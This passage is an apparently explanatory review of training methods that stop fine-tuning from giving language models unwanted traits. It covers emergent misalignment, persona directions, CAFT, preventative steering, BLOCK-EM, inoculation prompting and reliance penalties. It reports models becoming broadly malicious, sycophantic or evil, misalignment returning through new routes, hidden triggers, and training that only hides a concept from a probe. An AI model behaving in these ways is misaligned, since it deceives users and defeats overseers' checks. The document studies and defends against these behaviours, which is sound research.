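The activation runs trained adapters on seven types of weight matrix in each layer, while the gradient runs trained them on only the two types that write into the residual stream. Comparing 0.0% directly with 26.6% would therefore mix the effect of where the projection acted with the effect of which matrices could learn. Compared with baselines that trained the same matrices, removing the persona from the activations lowered misalignment by 27.7 points, and removing it from the gradient lowered it by 0.1 points.

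The random-direction control shows that deleting an arbitrary few directions from the activations is not enough. It matches the persona projection in its layers and number of directions, but not in how strongly the model uses those directions, and Nadaf drew only one random set. A fairer comparison would remove other directions that carry as much of the model's activity as the persona directions do.

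The last row of the table resembles the example with a and b. The persona part of the gradient can produce some misalignment on its own. But deleting that part doesn't reduce misalignment, because the rest of the gradient is enough to produce the full amount.

A likely reason is that the model's original weights already write along the persona directions when they receive the right input. An adapter can supply that input without writing along those directions itself. Projecting the persona directions out of the activations removes the persona signal at the three layers, whichever weights produced it, so strengthening the signal there no longer lowers the loss.

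The choice of directions also matters. In another experiment, Nadaf took eight directions from the weight changes of three already misaligned models and blocked weight changes along them during a new fine-tune. A measure of the model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. Judged misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. Blocking weight changes can thus have some effect if the directions come from real updates. Nadaf's edits to finished models, however, used the persona directions and left the disposition in place.

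### What the successful projection cost

Nadaf had required the narrow task score to stay within five points of the ordinary run's score, but it fell by 90 points, to zero. The fine-tuned model was no longer broadly misaligned, but it had not learned to give bad financial advice either.

The collapse is hard to interpret because the judge rates both outcomes on the same alignment scale. An answer counts as broadly misaligned below 30 and as bad advice on the training topic below 50, so anything that raises alignment everywhere will push both measures to zero. The projection may have blocked a misaligned persona specifically, or it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish the two. Giving reckless advice may also be part of the persona itself. Arithmetic has less in common with pirate speech than reckless advice has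 with a misaligned persona, so it might survive a similar projection better, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

The linear model predicts that a blocked behaviour will return by another route if the data keeps rewarding it. Nadaf saw no sign of this. After a second pass over the data, misalignment was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% in an ordinary run of the same length. Misalignment did return by the second pass under BLOCK-EM, which penalises the relevant features instead of deleting them. Two passes may be too few for a new route to form, or the data may not reward the persona strongly enough once the original route is blocked.

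Small changes to the operation can reverse the result. Projection sets the component along a direction to zero, whereas steering away subtracts a multiple of the direction and can make the component negative. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering the activations away from a persona direction. Broad misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Steering along random directions left misalignment at or below the baseline. The pattern held over three runs at each size.

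Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, as Nadaf summarises it, is that the subtraction drives the persona component negative and training then compensates. Fine-tuning at right angles to a persona direction did reduce misalignment in their tests, but they say the effect of removal depends on the data. They expect it to work when the persona is a shortcut to a task such as writing insecure code, where the answers are not openly harmful. When the answers are openly harmful, they argue, the persona is only one part of a solution spread across the network, and removing it can backfire.

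### A claim of provable blocking

*Beyond Memorization* (Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, 2025) makes the most direct case for gradient projection. It applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The goal is to let a model learn from copyrighted images without learning the protected details, and the paper describes this safeguard as provable.

One of their examples is a picture of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. The wanted caption is "a panda doing kung fu", and a forbidden caption describes Po's shorts, ears and fur. At each update, the method computes one gradient for the image with the wanted caption and another for the same image with the forbidden caption. It then subtracts some of the second from the first:

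new gradient = g_main − λ × (g_main · g_feat) ÷ |g_feat|² × g_feat

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary projection formula for a direction that need not have unit length. Finally, the method rescales the result to the length of g_main.

This is a better design than blocking a direction fixed in advance, because the forbidden gradient covers all the trainable weights and the method recomputes it as the model changes. In the two-weight example, if the forbidden loss were the same as the training loss, its gradient would include b as well as a, and the projection would also block the slow route.

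Kothandaraman and Pytlarz prove something narrower than "provable" suggests. Their first theorem shows that with λ = 1 the new gradient is at right angles to g_feat, so a sufficiently small step leaves the loss on that image with that forbidden caption unchanged to first order. The theorem doesn't cover the accumulated effect of thousands of steps of ordinary size, or other descriptions of the same character.

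The second theorem concerns "memorization capacity", defined as the squared length of the weight vector's component along g_feat. A step at right angles to g_feat cannot change this component. But g_feat changes direction after every update, so the theorem doesn't limit what happens over a whole run. Memorization capacity is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. In the two-weight example, when weight a is blocked, the component along the blocked direction stays at zero for all 575 steps while weight b fits the data.

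Kothandaraman and Pytlarz also say that any adversarial prompt for the protected feature would produce a gradient within the blocked subspace. They assume this without proving it, and the subspace has only one dimension.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the tested models. Training became unstable at λ = 1, so the experiments use λ = 0.1, which leaves 90% of the forbidden component in each update before rescaling.

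The experiments fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and prompted it with the wanted captions from training. A copy-detection network then scored how closely the output resembled the training image, with higher scores for closer copies:

| Training images | Trainable parameters | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per model | 1.7 million | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 1.7 million | 0.34 | 0.33 |
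| 80 | 54.4 million | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 395 | 54.4 million | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 2,413 | 108.8 million | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The drops are large in the bottom two rows, and the pictures matched their captions about as well as before. In all but the top row, both models also used existing defences against memorisation, so the projection improved on those defences. It also helped against an attacker who searches for the prompt most likely to reproduce a given image. In the three settings tested, the scores under this attack fell from 0.29 to 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.25, although in two of them image quality missed Kothandaraman and Pytlarz's threshold.

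This is good evidence that the method reduces copying in a run of a given length, but weaker evidence that it blocks a chosen feature. The score measures how similar whole images are, not whether a feature such as Po's shorts is present. The experiment also lacks a control like Nadaf's, which subtracted a random direction of the same size, so some of the drop could come from general interference with memorising.

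The results also do not show whether the projection blocks learning or only delays it. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz report one score for each setting without tracking it as training continues, and they do not train the protected models again without the projection. The method nearly doubles training time because every update on a sensitive image needs the additional gradient.

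## Can fine-tuning teach a task without its side effects?

A model can learn to write insecure code in at least two ways. It can take on a generally malicious character, or it can learn only the narrow habit. Both fit the training answers, but only the first also makes the model say that AIs should enslave humans. When the data allows an alternative to the unwanted solution, blocking that solution is easier than in Fel and colleagues' toy networks, where only the unwanted feature could bring the loss all the way back down.

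Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who helped develop one of the methods below, argues that how strong a block must be depends on whether training has an acceptable way around it. Gradient descent generally takes the easiest route to a lower loss, so if an acceptable route exists, the block only has to make the unwanted route harder than that one. Otherwise, the block must withstand whatever training does to it.

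The example with weights a and b shows the difference once it has a third weight. Let a and b both serve the unwanted solution, and let c be an acceptable solution with half the effect of a:

½(1 − a − 0.2b − 0.5c)²

Weights that start at zero grow in proportion to their effects, so each one's share of the final prediction is proportional to the square of its effect. After ordinary training, a and b produce 81% of the prediction and c produces 19%. If the developer blocks a, the network can still learn the unwanted solution through b, but b produces only 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.25), or 14%, of the prediction. Training stops increasing b once the error reaches zero.

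This works only if the acceptable solution fits the data about as well as the unwanted one, because any remaining error would keep rewarding b. In the pirate example, a model can't predict "matey" without some pirate speech, but it could learn to talk like a pirate only when doing sums.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering and BLOCK-EM all act on features during fine-tuning, and the finished model then runs without any intervention.

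### Removing a concept while the model trains

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. The method starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run to show what the model would learn without intervention. The researchers subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions that account for most of the difference. SAE features are another source of candidate directions.

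Someone then reads the passages where each candidate is strongest and decides whether that candidate represents an unwanted concept. For insecure code, some candidates responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. The search uses only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so it needs no examples of the misbehaviour the developer wants to prevent.

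Next, the researchers fine-tune the original model again while projecting the chosen directions out of its activations:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, which are orthogonal and have length one. The projection also filters the gradient, as in Fel and colleagues' network. The researchers remove the projection after training.

When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, CAFT with PCA directions reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code, whereas the model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* lost the ability to do its narrow task along with its misalignment. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's expectation that removal works better for insecure code than for openly harmful answers.

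A method that merely slowed learning would also reduce misalignment, so kh4dien and colleagues compared CAFT with training on fewer examples. They found much less misalignment under CAFT for the same amount of insecure code. Directions that a researcher chose by reading also worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

Two multiple-choice tasks test the argument about alternative solutions more directly, because in each, two rules fit the training data. In one, the model picks the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically, but in every training example this pronoun also matches a gender stereotype about the profession mentioned. In the other, each prompt contains two questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar, and the model has to answer only one of them. The test data reverses the correlation, so a model that has learned the wrong rule gets nearly everything wrong.

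CAFT raised accuracy on the reversed data from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. In a workshop version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues report that removing SAE features eliminated the gender shortcut and succeeded in 12 of 16 double-question cases. One task where CAFT failed paired a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers could not find features that separated the two concepts.

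The method depends on how well a developer can find and interpret the directions. PCA worked better for insecure code and SAEs for the multiple-choice tasks, so a developer may have to try both. Interpreting the candidate directions takes a lot of manual work, and automated labelling was less accurate. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that a model might find a way around the projection, or learn another unwanted rule that nobody thought to block. For emergent misalignment, they expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better when a developer has them.

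It is also unclear why CAFT works. Setting part of an activation to zero can change the model's behaviour as well as the gradient. For example, if a model's component along a "malicious" direction is normally negative, setting it to zero makes the model more malicious during training. CAFT's developers later tested the two effects separately in two models. Changing the activations while letting the full gradient through worked almost as well as CAFT in one model but did nothing in the other, where projecting only the gradient recovered most of the benefit. Gradient projection can therefore work, at least when it filters the signal passing back through the layers and the model has another way to fit the data.

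### Supplying the trait so that the weights need not learn it

Preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training, does on purpose what CAFT may sometimes do by accident.

The added direction is a persona vector, which represents a character trait. To build one for "evil", researchers prompt a model to answer questions in an evil way and in a decent way, and a second model discards answers that don't fit. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract the decent average from the evil one. During fine-tuning, they add the resulting vector v to the activations at one or more layers:

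h ← h + εv

where ε sets the strength.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied this method at Goodfire and MATS, a research training programme. McGrath is one of the authors. They fine-tuned small chat models on data that expresses a trait, and a judge model scored the trait from 0 to 100 in the finished models' answers:

| Trait in the data | Model | Ordinary training | With steering |
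|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, moderate | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Evil, intense | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen3-4B | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Pirate speech | Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 2.5 |

The pirate result comes close to McGrath's original example, but it doesn't include a score for something the model should have learned from the same texts. Grant and colleagues did test this for the evil trait, using a version of the data written entirely in capitals. A selective defence would block the evil trait but still let the model learn to write in capitals. At a steering strength of ε = 2, the share of capitals fell from 99.4% to 50.8%, so steering also blocked about half of this harmless behaviour. Strengths of 3 and above suppressed the evil trait further but also blocked the capitals.

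On the intense evil data, the average loss was 3.70 without steering, reached its lowest point at ε = 0.75, and rose to 3.97 at ε = 2. The protection kept improving as ε rose, even when the loss was higher than without steering. The usual explanation, that the added vector lowers the loss and so leaves less for the weights to learn, therefore holds only for weak steering.

A short calculation explains how both can be true. Since steering adds εv at every token, the loss changes with ε at the rate

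dL/dε = sum over tokens of (gradient at the token · v)

While this sum is negative, a stronger trait would lower the loss, so training tends to amplify the trait. The sum is zero where the loss is lowest. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than best fits the data, and training pushes the weights away from the trait to compensate. Steering at ε = 2 reversed the training signal along the evil direction on average.

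This push in the opposite direction can also weaken a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues made a model evil, then trained it on more evil data. It ended up 61 points less evil with steering than without.

The researchers also changed the gradient directly, without steering. After one pass over the evil data, ordinary training gave an evil score of 90.0. Deleting the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer gave 89.6, while forcing that component to point away from evil gave 0.5. The deletion result matches Nadaf's finding that removing the persona part of the gradient achieves nothing. Forcing the sign is impractical because doing it for more than one pass made the models incoherent. The gradient's component along the evil direction also explains only part of how preventative steering works. When the researchers deleted it during a steered run, the evil score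 rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 90.0 from ordinary training.

Preventative steering can limit a side effect of fine-tuning while preserving most of what the model learns. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. They expected this to increase hallucination, since new facts, like invented ones, are absent from the model's earlier training, and teaching it to state either could make it more likely to make things up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to keep hallucination at its original level, accuracy was 79%. When they instead fine-tuned normally and subtracted the vector each time the model ran, reducing hallucination to the same level lowered accuracy to 37%.

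Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Grant and colleagues steered only one. This may partly explain why hallucination barely fell in the table above, although the training data also differed.

General knowledge scores hardly changed in Chen and Arditi's tests, but these scores can miss other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured how often three models carried out harmful requests after steered fine-tuning. With the strongest steering against hallucination, the rate on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in a Llama model, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% in two Qwen models. Yet the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above in all three. The fine-tuning data appears to have weakened refusals considerably, so much of the drop in harmful compliance may have come from undoing that damage.

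Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and some were harmful. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark. Results on a second benchmark did not change, and results on a third improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### BLOCK-EM: a penalty on selected features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026; presented at ICML) leaves a concept in place and penalises the model for strengthening it, whereas CAFT deletes the concept and preventative steering adds it. Its main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Goodfire SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32.

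Like CAFT, the method begins with an ordinary fine-tuning run that produces a misaligned model, in this case on bad financial advice. The researchers then choose features in three stages:

1. They run the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and keep the 250 features whose average strength rose most and the 250 whose strength fell most.
2. They test whether each feature affects behaviour. Pushing the original model along the feature's direction should make it more misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way should make it less so. About 80 features go through to the next stage.
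3. They try a range of strengths for each remaining feature, find the strongest push that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or less, and rank the features by their effect at that strength. The top 20 form the final set.

The last two stages matter because many features change during fine-tuning without causing the misbehaviour. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest changes in strength reduced it only partly.

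Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model. A frozen copy of that model reads the same text and provides a reference strength for each feature. Write z for a feature's current strength and z₀ for its strength in the frozen copy. The penalty is

penalty = average over tokens of [ Σ₊ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ₋ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The sum Σ₊ covers the features that rose in the misaligned model, and Σ₋ those that fell. The penalty is one-sided, so if a feature in Σ₊ has strength 1.0 in the frozen copy, a current strength of 1.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, but 0.6 adds nothing. Randomly swapping features between the two sums made the method much less effective.

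Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data made 40% of answers to unrelated test prompts misaligned, compared with none before. With λ = 1,000, the misaligned share fell to 21%, with almost no increase in incoherent answers. With λ = 100,000, the misaligned share fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

The penalty sends no gradient to the layers above layer 20, so they can adapt to offset its effect. Freezing these layers gave a better result, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its usual level.

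Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the same 20 features, with no new search, to fine-tune on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment averaged over the six was 93% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by a relative 4.14%. "Performance" here means giving the bad advice in the training data, so the models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less of the broader misalignment. A larger set of 42 features reduced misalignment further, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction, ranging from 95% to 98%.

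The transfer between subjects suggests that the features concern misalignment in general rather than finance. The method also worked on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with its own SAE and features. However, the misalignment test has only 29 prompts, and the six-domain averages come from two runs per domain, so a difference of a few points means little.

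### How misalignment comes back

All these results come from one pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. In one run with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had become misaligned without reactivating the penalised features.

One possible explanation is that the SAE's features changed meaning during training. The SAE still reconstructed the layer-20 activations accurately, which counts against this but doesn't rule it out, because accurate overall reconstruction is only weak evidence about any single feature. Another possibility is that the layers above layer 20 learned to produce the misalignment themselves, but the misalignment still came back when the researchers froze those layers.

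They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as both process the same text. As the misaligned model wrote each new token, they replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The layers above kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights produce the misalignment only when a signal for it is already present at layer 20.

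A second patching experiment replaced activations only on the prompt, one layer at a time. Patching layers below layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching those above it, which also suggests that the new route starts early in the network.

Patching replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't identify which directions carry the signal. To find them, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search on the model that had become misaligned again. They found new layer-20 features that could still induce or repair misalignment, with an average effect about 60% that of the original set. Training had therefore probably moved the signal to directions that the penalty did not cover, much as it moves the unwanted feature in Fel and colleagues' linear network.

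Adding newly found features to the penalty, for a total of 100, kept misalignment lower throughout longer runs but did not fully prevent it. Larger feature sets tend to reduce performance on the narrow task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty can destabilise training. The penalty worked much less well at the last layer than at layer 20.

The return of misalignment limits Nanda's argument. The narrow solution fitted the data well enough for one pass, but the broad one apparently still improved the fit with further training. A developer could stop training early. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), early stopping alone avoids emergent misalignment completely in most cases and keeps over 90% of task performance. Early stopping worked for insecure code, but not for bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from the task.

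### How the methods compare

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives on the same six domains. One, KL regularisation, penalises changes in the model's predictions, like the simple method that did well in Azarbal and colleagues' tests. Another, inoculation prompting, trains the model with an instruction to behave badly, such as "You give reckless financial advice", and removes the instruction afterwards. The other two were preventative steering and ordinary steering of the finished model. At similar task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the alternatives.

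*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in this comparison. When the unwanted behaviour is a broader version of the wanted one, as emergent misalignment is of bad financial advice, a method can score well by limiting all generalisation. But developers usually want the useful behaviour to generalise. For example, a model that learns arithmetic from sums in pirate dialect should also be able to do arithmetic outside that dialect.

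Riché and colleagues therefore built nine tests in which both behaviours should generalise. In one, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. The model should learn to answer in French everywhere without becoming misaligned. They did not test BLOCK-EM, but they did compare the other training methods:

- KL regularisation did worst overall, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each test.
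- CAFT did less well on average than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. An automated judge chose its directions, however, and the original work had found human readers to be better at this.
- Inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods.
- Their own method did slightly better still. It attaches a frozen LoRA adapter that already has the unwanted trait, trains a second adapter on the task and then discards the first.

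The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues, like Ustaomeroglu and Qu, developed one of the competing methods. The results consistently show that KL regularisation is weak, but they don't establish which of the other methods is best.

Inoculation prompting also left hidden triggers like those in *Conditional misalignment*. These triggers even included prompts that negated the training instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." The method depends on the model following the training instruction. In three tests where the model would not or could not do so, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two.

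Inoculation prompting and steering can also give different results on the same data. With the settings that Grant and colleagues chose for comparability, the two methods were about equally effective against the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting left an evil score of 0.9 and steering left 55.8. But inoculation prompting did little to reduce a trait that the model already had.

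Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and a trait added during training changes what it tries. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an evil trait during reinforcement learning can stop a model from learning the task at all. But Riché and colleagues cite a report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, so the outcome probably depends on the task and on how the developer adds the trait.

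## Can a model be trained not to rely on a concept it still represents?

A program that screens résumés may need to recognise an applicant's gender, for example to choose the right pronoun in a reply, but it should not use gender to score the application. Deleting the concept from the activations, as CAFT does during training, goes further than the developer needs in this case.

Fel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A reliance rule limits which concepts may affect an output. For example, the screener's score should stay the same if only the applicant's gender changes. An expression rule limits which concepts may appear in the outputs or activations. For example, a chat model should not write instructions for making a bomb. A model can rely on a concept without expressing it in its answers. The chat model has to detect that a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful in order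 to refuse it.

Their method, Mechanistic Shaping, builds either kind of rule into the training objective. Goodfire published it nine months after McGrath's essay on intentional design, and McGrath is one of its two senior authors. The developer doesn't sort each update into features and discard some of them, as in the pirate example. Instead, the developer measures how badly the model breaks the rule and trains it to

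minimise task loss, subject to violation ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of violation the developer will tolerate. In practice, the violation becomes a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

A larger λ makes it more costly to break the rule, though a finite λ may not enforce it exactly.

### Penalising reliance

Fel and colleagues measure reliance by splitting the network at a chosen layer. Write z for the activations there, s(z) for the score that the remaining layers compute from them, and v for a direction of length one that represents gender. The simplest measure is the slope of the score along v, and the violation is its average square:

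violation = average over examples of (∇s(z) · v)²

Suppose the activations are (experience, gender) and the score is 2 × experience + 0.5 × gender. The slope along gender is 0.5 for every résumé, so the violation is 0.25. Training can eliminate the violation by lowering the weight on gender to 0, while the gender activation stays available for choosing a pronoun.

The paper tests seven measures of this kind. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by z · v, the amount of the concept in the activations. Shuffle replaces z · v with its value from another example and records how much the score changes, as if two applicants had swapped genders. If the score is a weighted sum w · z of fixed activations, all seven penalties are proportional to (w · v)², so they lead to the same solutions. In that case, if some optimal solution ignores the concept, any positive λ selects it.

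The measures differ more when the activations also change. A model can lower the Gradient × Input penalty by giving gender less influence on the score or by no longer representing gender along v. Fel and colleagues observed both outcomes. Blocking the gradient through the z · v factor made the model keep the concept but stop using it.

### Birds on the wrong background

The first test uses the waterbird example. All 2,066 training photographs show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, but the test set shows every bird on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

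To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and subtracted the average activation for the land versions from the average for the water versions. They then trained all the weights of DINOv2, an image model. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training, between 93% and 97.7% with a penalty at the last layer, depending on the measure, and between 85.9% and 93.8% with a penalty at the ninth block.

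These gains are large, but the 64 pairs show the same bird against different backgrounds, which the training data lacks. The pairs need no bird labels, so they take less work to make than a balanced training set. A developer still has to know that the background is the problem to make them.

Training can undo the effect of a fixed projection or a penalty along a fixed direction, so Fel and colleagues recompute the penalty's direction, usually every 100 steps. With 5,000 steps between updates, the background's influence on the score grew back each time, but updating every 50 steps prevented this.

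The experiments also included methods that erase the background from the activations. One is LEACE, a formula that changes the activations so that their averages for land and water backgrounds coincide. A new linear probe at the ninth block could then barely detect the background, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again two layers later.

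A network can still distinguish land from water backgrounds when their average activations are equal. Suppose land images produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and water images produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two groups, but the product of the two numbers in each pair is 1 for land and −1 for water. A later layer can compute that product. Ordinary projection left the background recoverable in the same way at the same block.

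### The best detector can be the wrong direction to penalise

A linear probe finds the direction that best detects a concept, but penalising that direction may not work best. In a test with fixed activations, using the probe's direction as v gave a worst-group accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 90% for the difference between averages.

A penalty along a detector's direction can miss a classifier's reliance on the background, because a good detector also cancels out unrelated variation. Let b be the background and n some unrelated quantity, such as brightness, and let the activations be (b + n, n). Changing the background moves the activations along (1, 0), which is the direction that the difference between averages recovers. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to remove n, so its direction is (1, −1). A classifier that adds the two numbers has weights (1,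 1), which are at right angles to (1, −1), so the penalty along the detector's direction is zero. Yet the classifier's score is b + 2n, which still depends on the background. A penalty along (1, 0) would be nonzero for this classifier.

### Rules made from the model's own features

A developer can also make a reliance rule conditional by applying the penalty only when a chosen SAE feature is active. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a golf ball by its tee when a tee is visible and by the ball otherwise, although nobody had marked the tees in the images. Hiding the tee lowered the classifier's output for "golf ball" by about 27%, and hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%. The rule has no practical use, but it shows that the method can control reliance quite finely.

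In a medical test, a language model chose which features to penalise. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, and in the 1,152 training images every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Fel and colleagues took the 120 SAE features that best separated the two groups and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how likely each was to be a spurious cue. One version of the prompt described the problem with drains. The other asked only for cues that are not evidence of a collapsed lung, and Claude flagged heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders as well as drains.

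Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. The better penalties matched or exceeded the accuracy of balanced training with either set of flagged features. When the direction was computed from drain labels, simply erasing it worked about as well as the penalties, as expected for a linear classifier on fixed activations.

The medical result is weaker than it looks. The test set has 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires drain labels, so the language model replaced the labels for finding the direction but not for tuning the method.

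### Explaining away an unwanted concept

Language models pick up many of their habits in preference training, of which DPO is one form. Bhalla and colleagues describe a family of methods for this stage that "explain away" an unwanted concept. They start from a standard result about the best possible model under a reward:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. They treat the reward as a sum of logarithms, one for each concept that people prefer. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so each concept multiplies the probability by its own factor.

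Suppose β is 1 and two answers start out equally likely. One scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for emojis, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.16 and 0.24, so training favours the less accurate answer. Explaining away the emojis removes their factor, which leaves 0.8 against 0.4 and makes the more accurate answer twice as likely as the other.

A developer can train a model not to rely on a concept such as emoji use with inoculation prompting or preventative steering, by filtering out answer pairs that differ in emojis, or by subtracting an emoji score from the reward. Subtracting a score, called reward shaping, can also teach a model the opposite of what the training data would otherwise teach. After training on Dolci had made models of 7 to 70 billion parameters more willing to answer harmful requests, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals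 of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

The product formula assumes that the concepts are independent, and the method works less well when they aren't. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce five formatting habits (bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables) one at a time, but targeting one usually reduced the others too. SAE features were more selective than linear probes but removed less of the formatting overall. The method has a different problem with concepts that are rare in the data, such as general sycophancy. Stronger reward shaping brought sycophancy back to about its level before preference training but no lower, and very strong shaping reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks.

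### Sycophancy with no sycophantic examples

OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during preference training, even though the data seems to contain no preference for sycophancy to explain away. After training, the model more often changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when a user says the answer is wrong. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that removing up to 60,000 preference pairs that a probe had linked to sycophancy had little effect, and that six alternatives to DPO produced at least as much sycophancy.

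Fel and colleagues repeated the search with a language model as judge. It flagged less than 1% of the data, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than preferred. The sycophancy probably comes from how the pairs were made. In most of them, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo may learn the general difference between the two models even from answers on neutral subjects.

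Here the score s(z) is the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. Fel and colleagues penalised this margin's reliance on a sycophancy direction, using the original preference pairs. In models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the penalty with Gradient × Input kept sycophancy near its level before preference training, while benchmark scores rose about as much as usual. Data filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. Preventative steering did better than these three but worse than the penalty.

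This result is the strongest evidence that a reliance penalty can do something simpler methods cannot. But the result depends on the choice of measure. Shuffle and Noise, which worked well on the birds, failed here. The test also covers only one form of sycophancy, giving in on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers estimated the direction from conversations of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the model would also flatter users less.

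### Penalising expression

An expression penalty starts with a reader, such as a probe, that scores each output for the unwanted concept. Suppose a model can give two answers to a prompt. The harmful answer has a positive score, the harmless one scores 0, and the model gives the harmful one with probability p. The expected violation is p × score, and the product rule splits any change in it into two terms:

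change in violation = score × (change in p) + p × (change in score)

The term with the change in p makes the harmful answer rarer. The term with the change in score leaves the answer as likely as before but alters the model's activations so that the probe gives it a lower score. This may remove the concept or only hide it from the probe.

A developer can treat the score as a fixed number during backpropagation, which removes the change in score from the gradient. The score can still drift between updates because the model that produces the activations is changing. If a frozen copy of the model processes the text instead, a given answer always gets the same score.

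### A frozen copy as the judge of facts

Goodfire first used the frozen-copy design to reduce hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims. Checking each claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, so they did this once to create labels, then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

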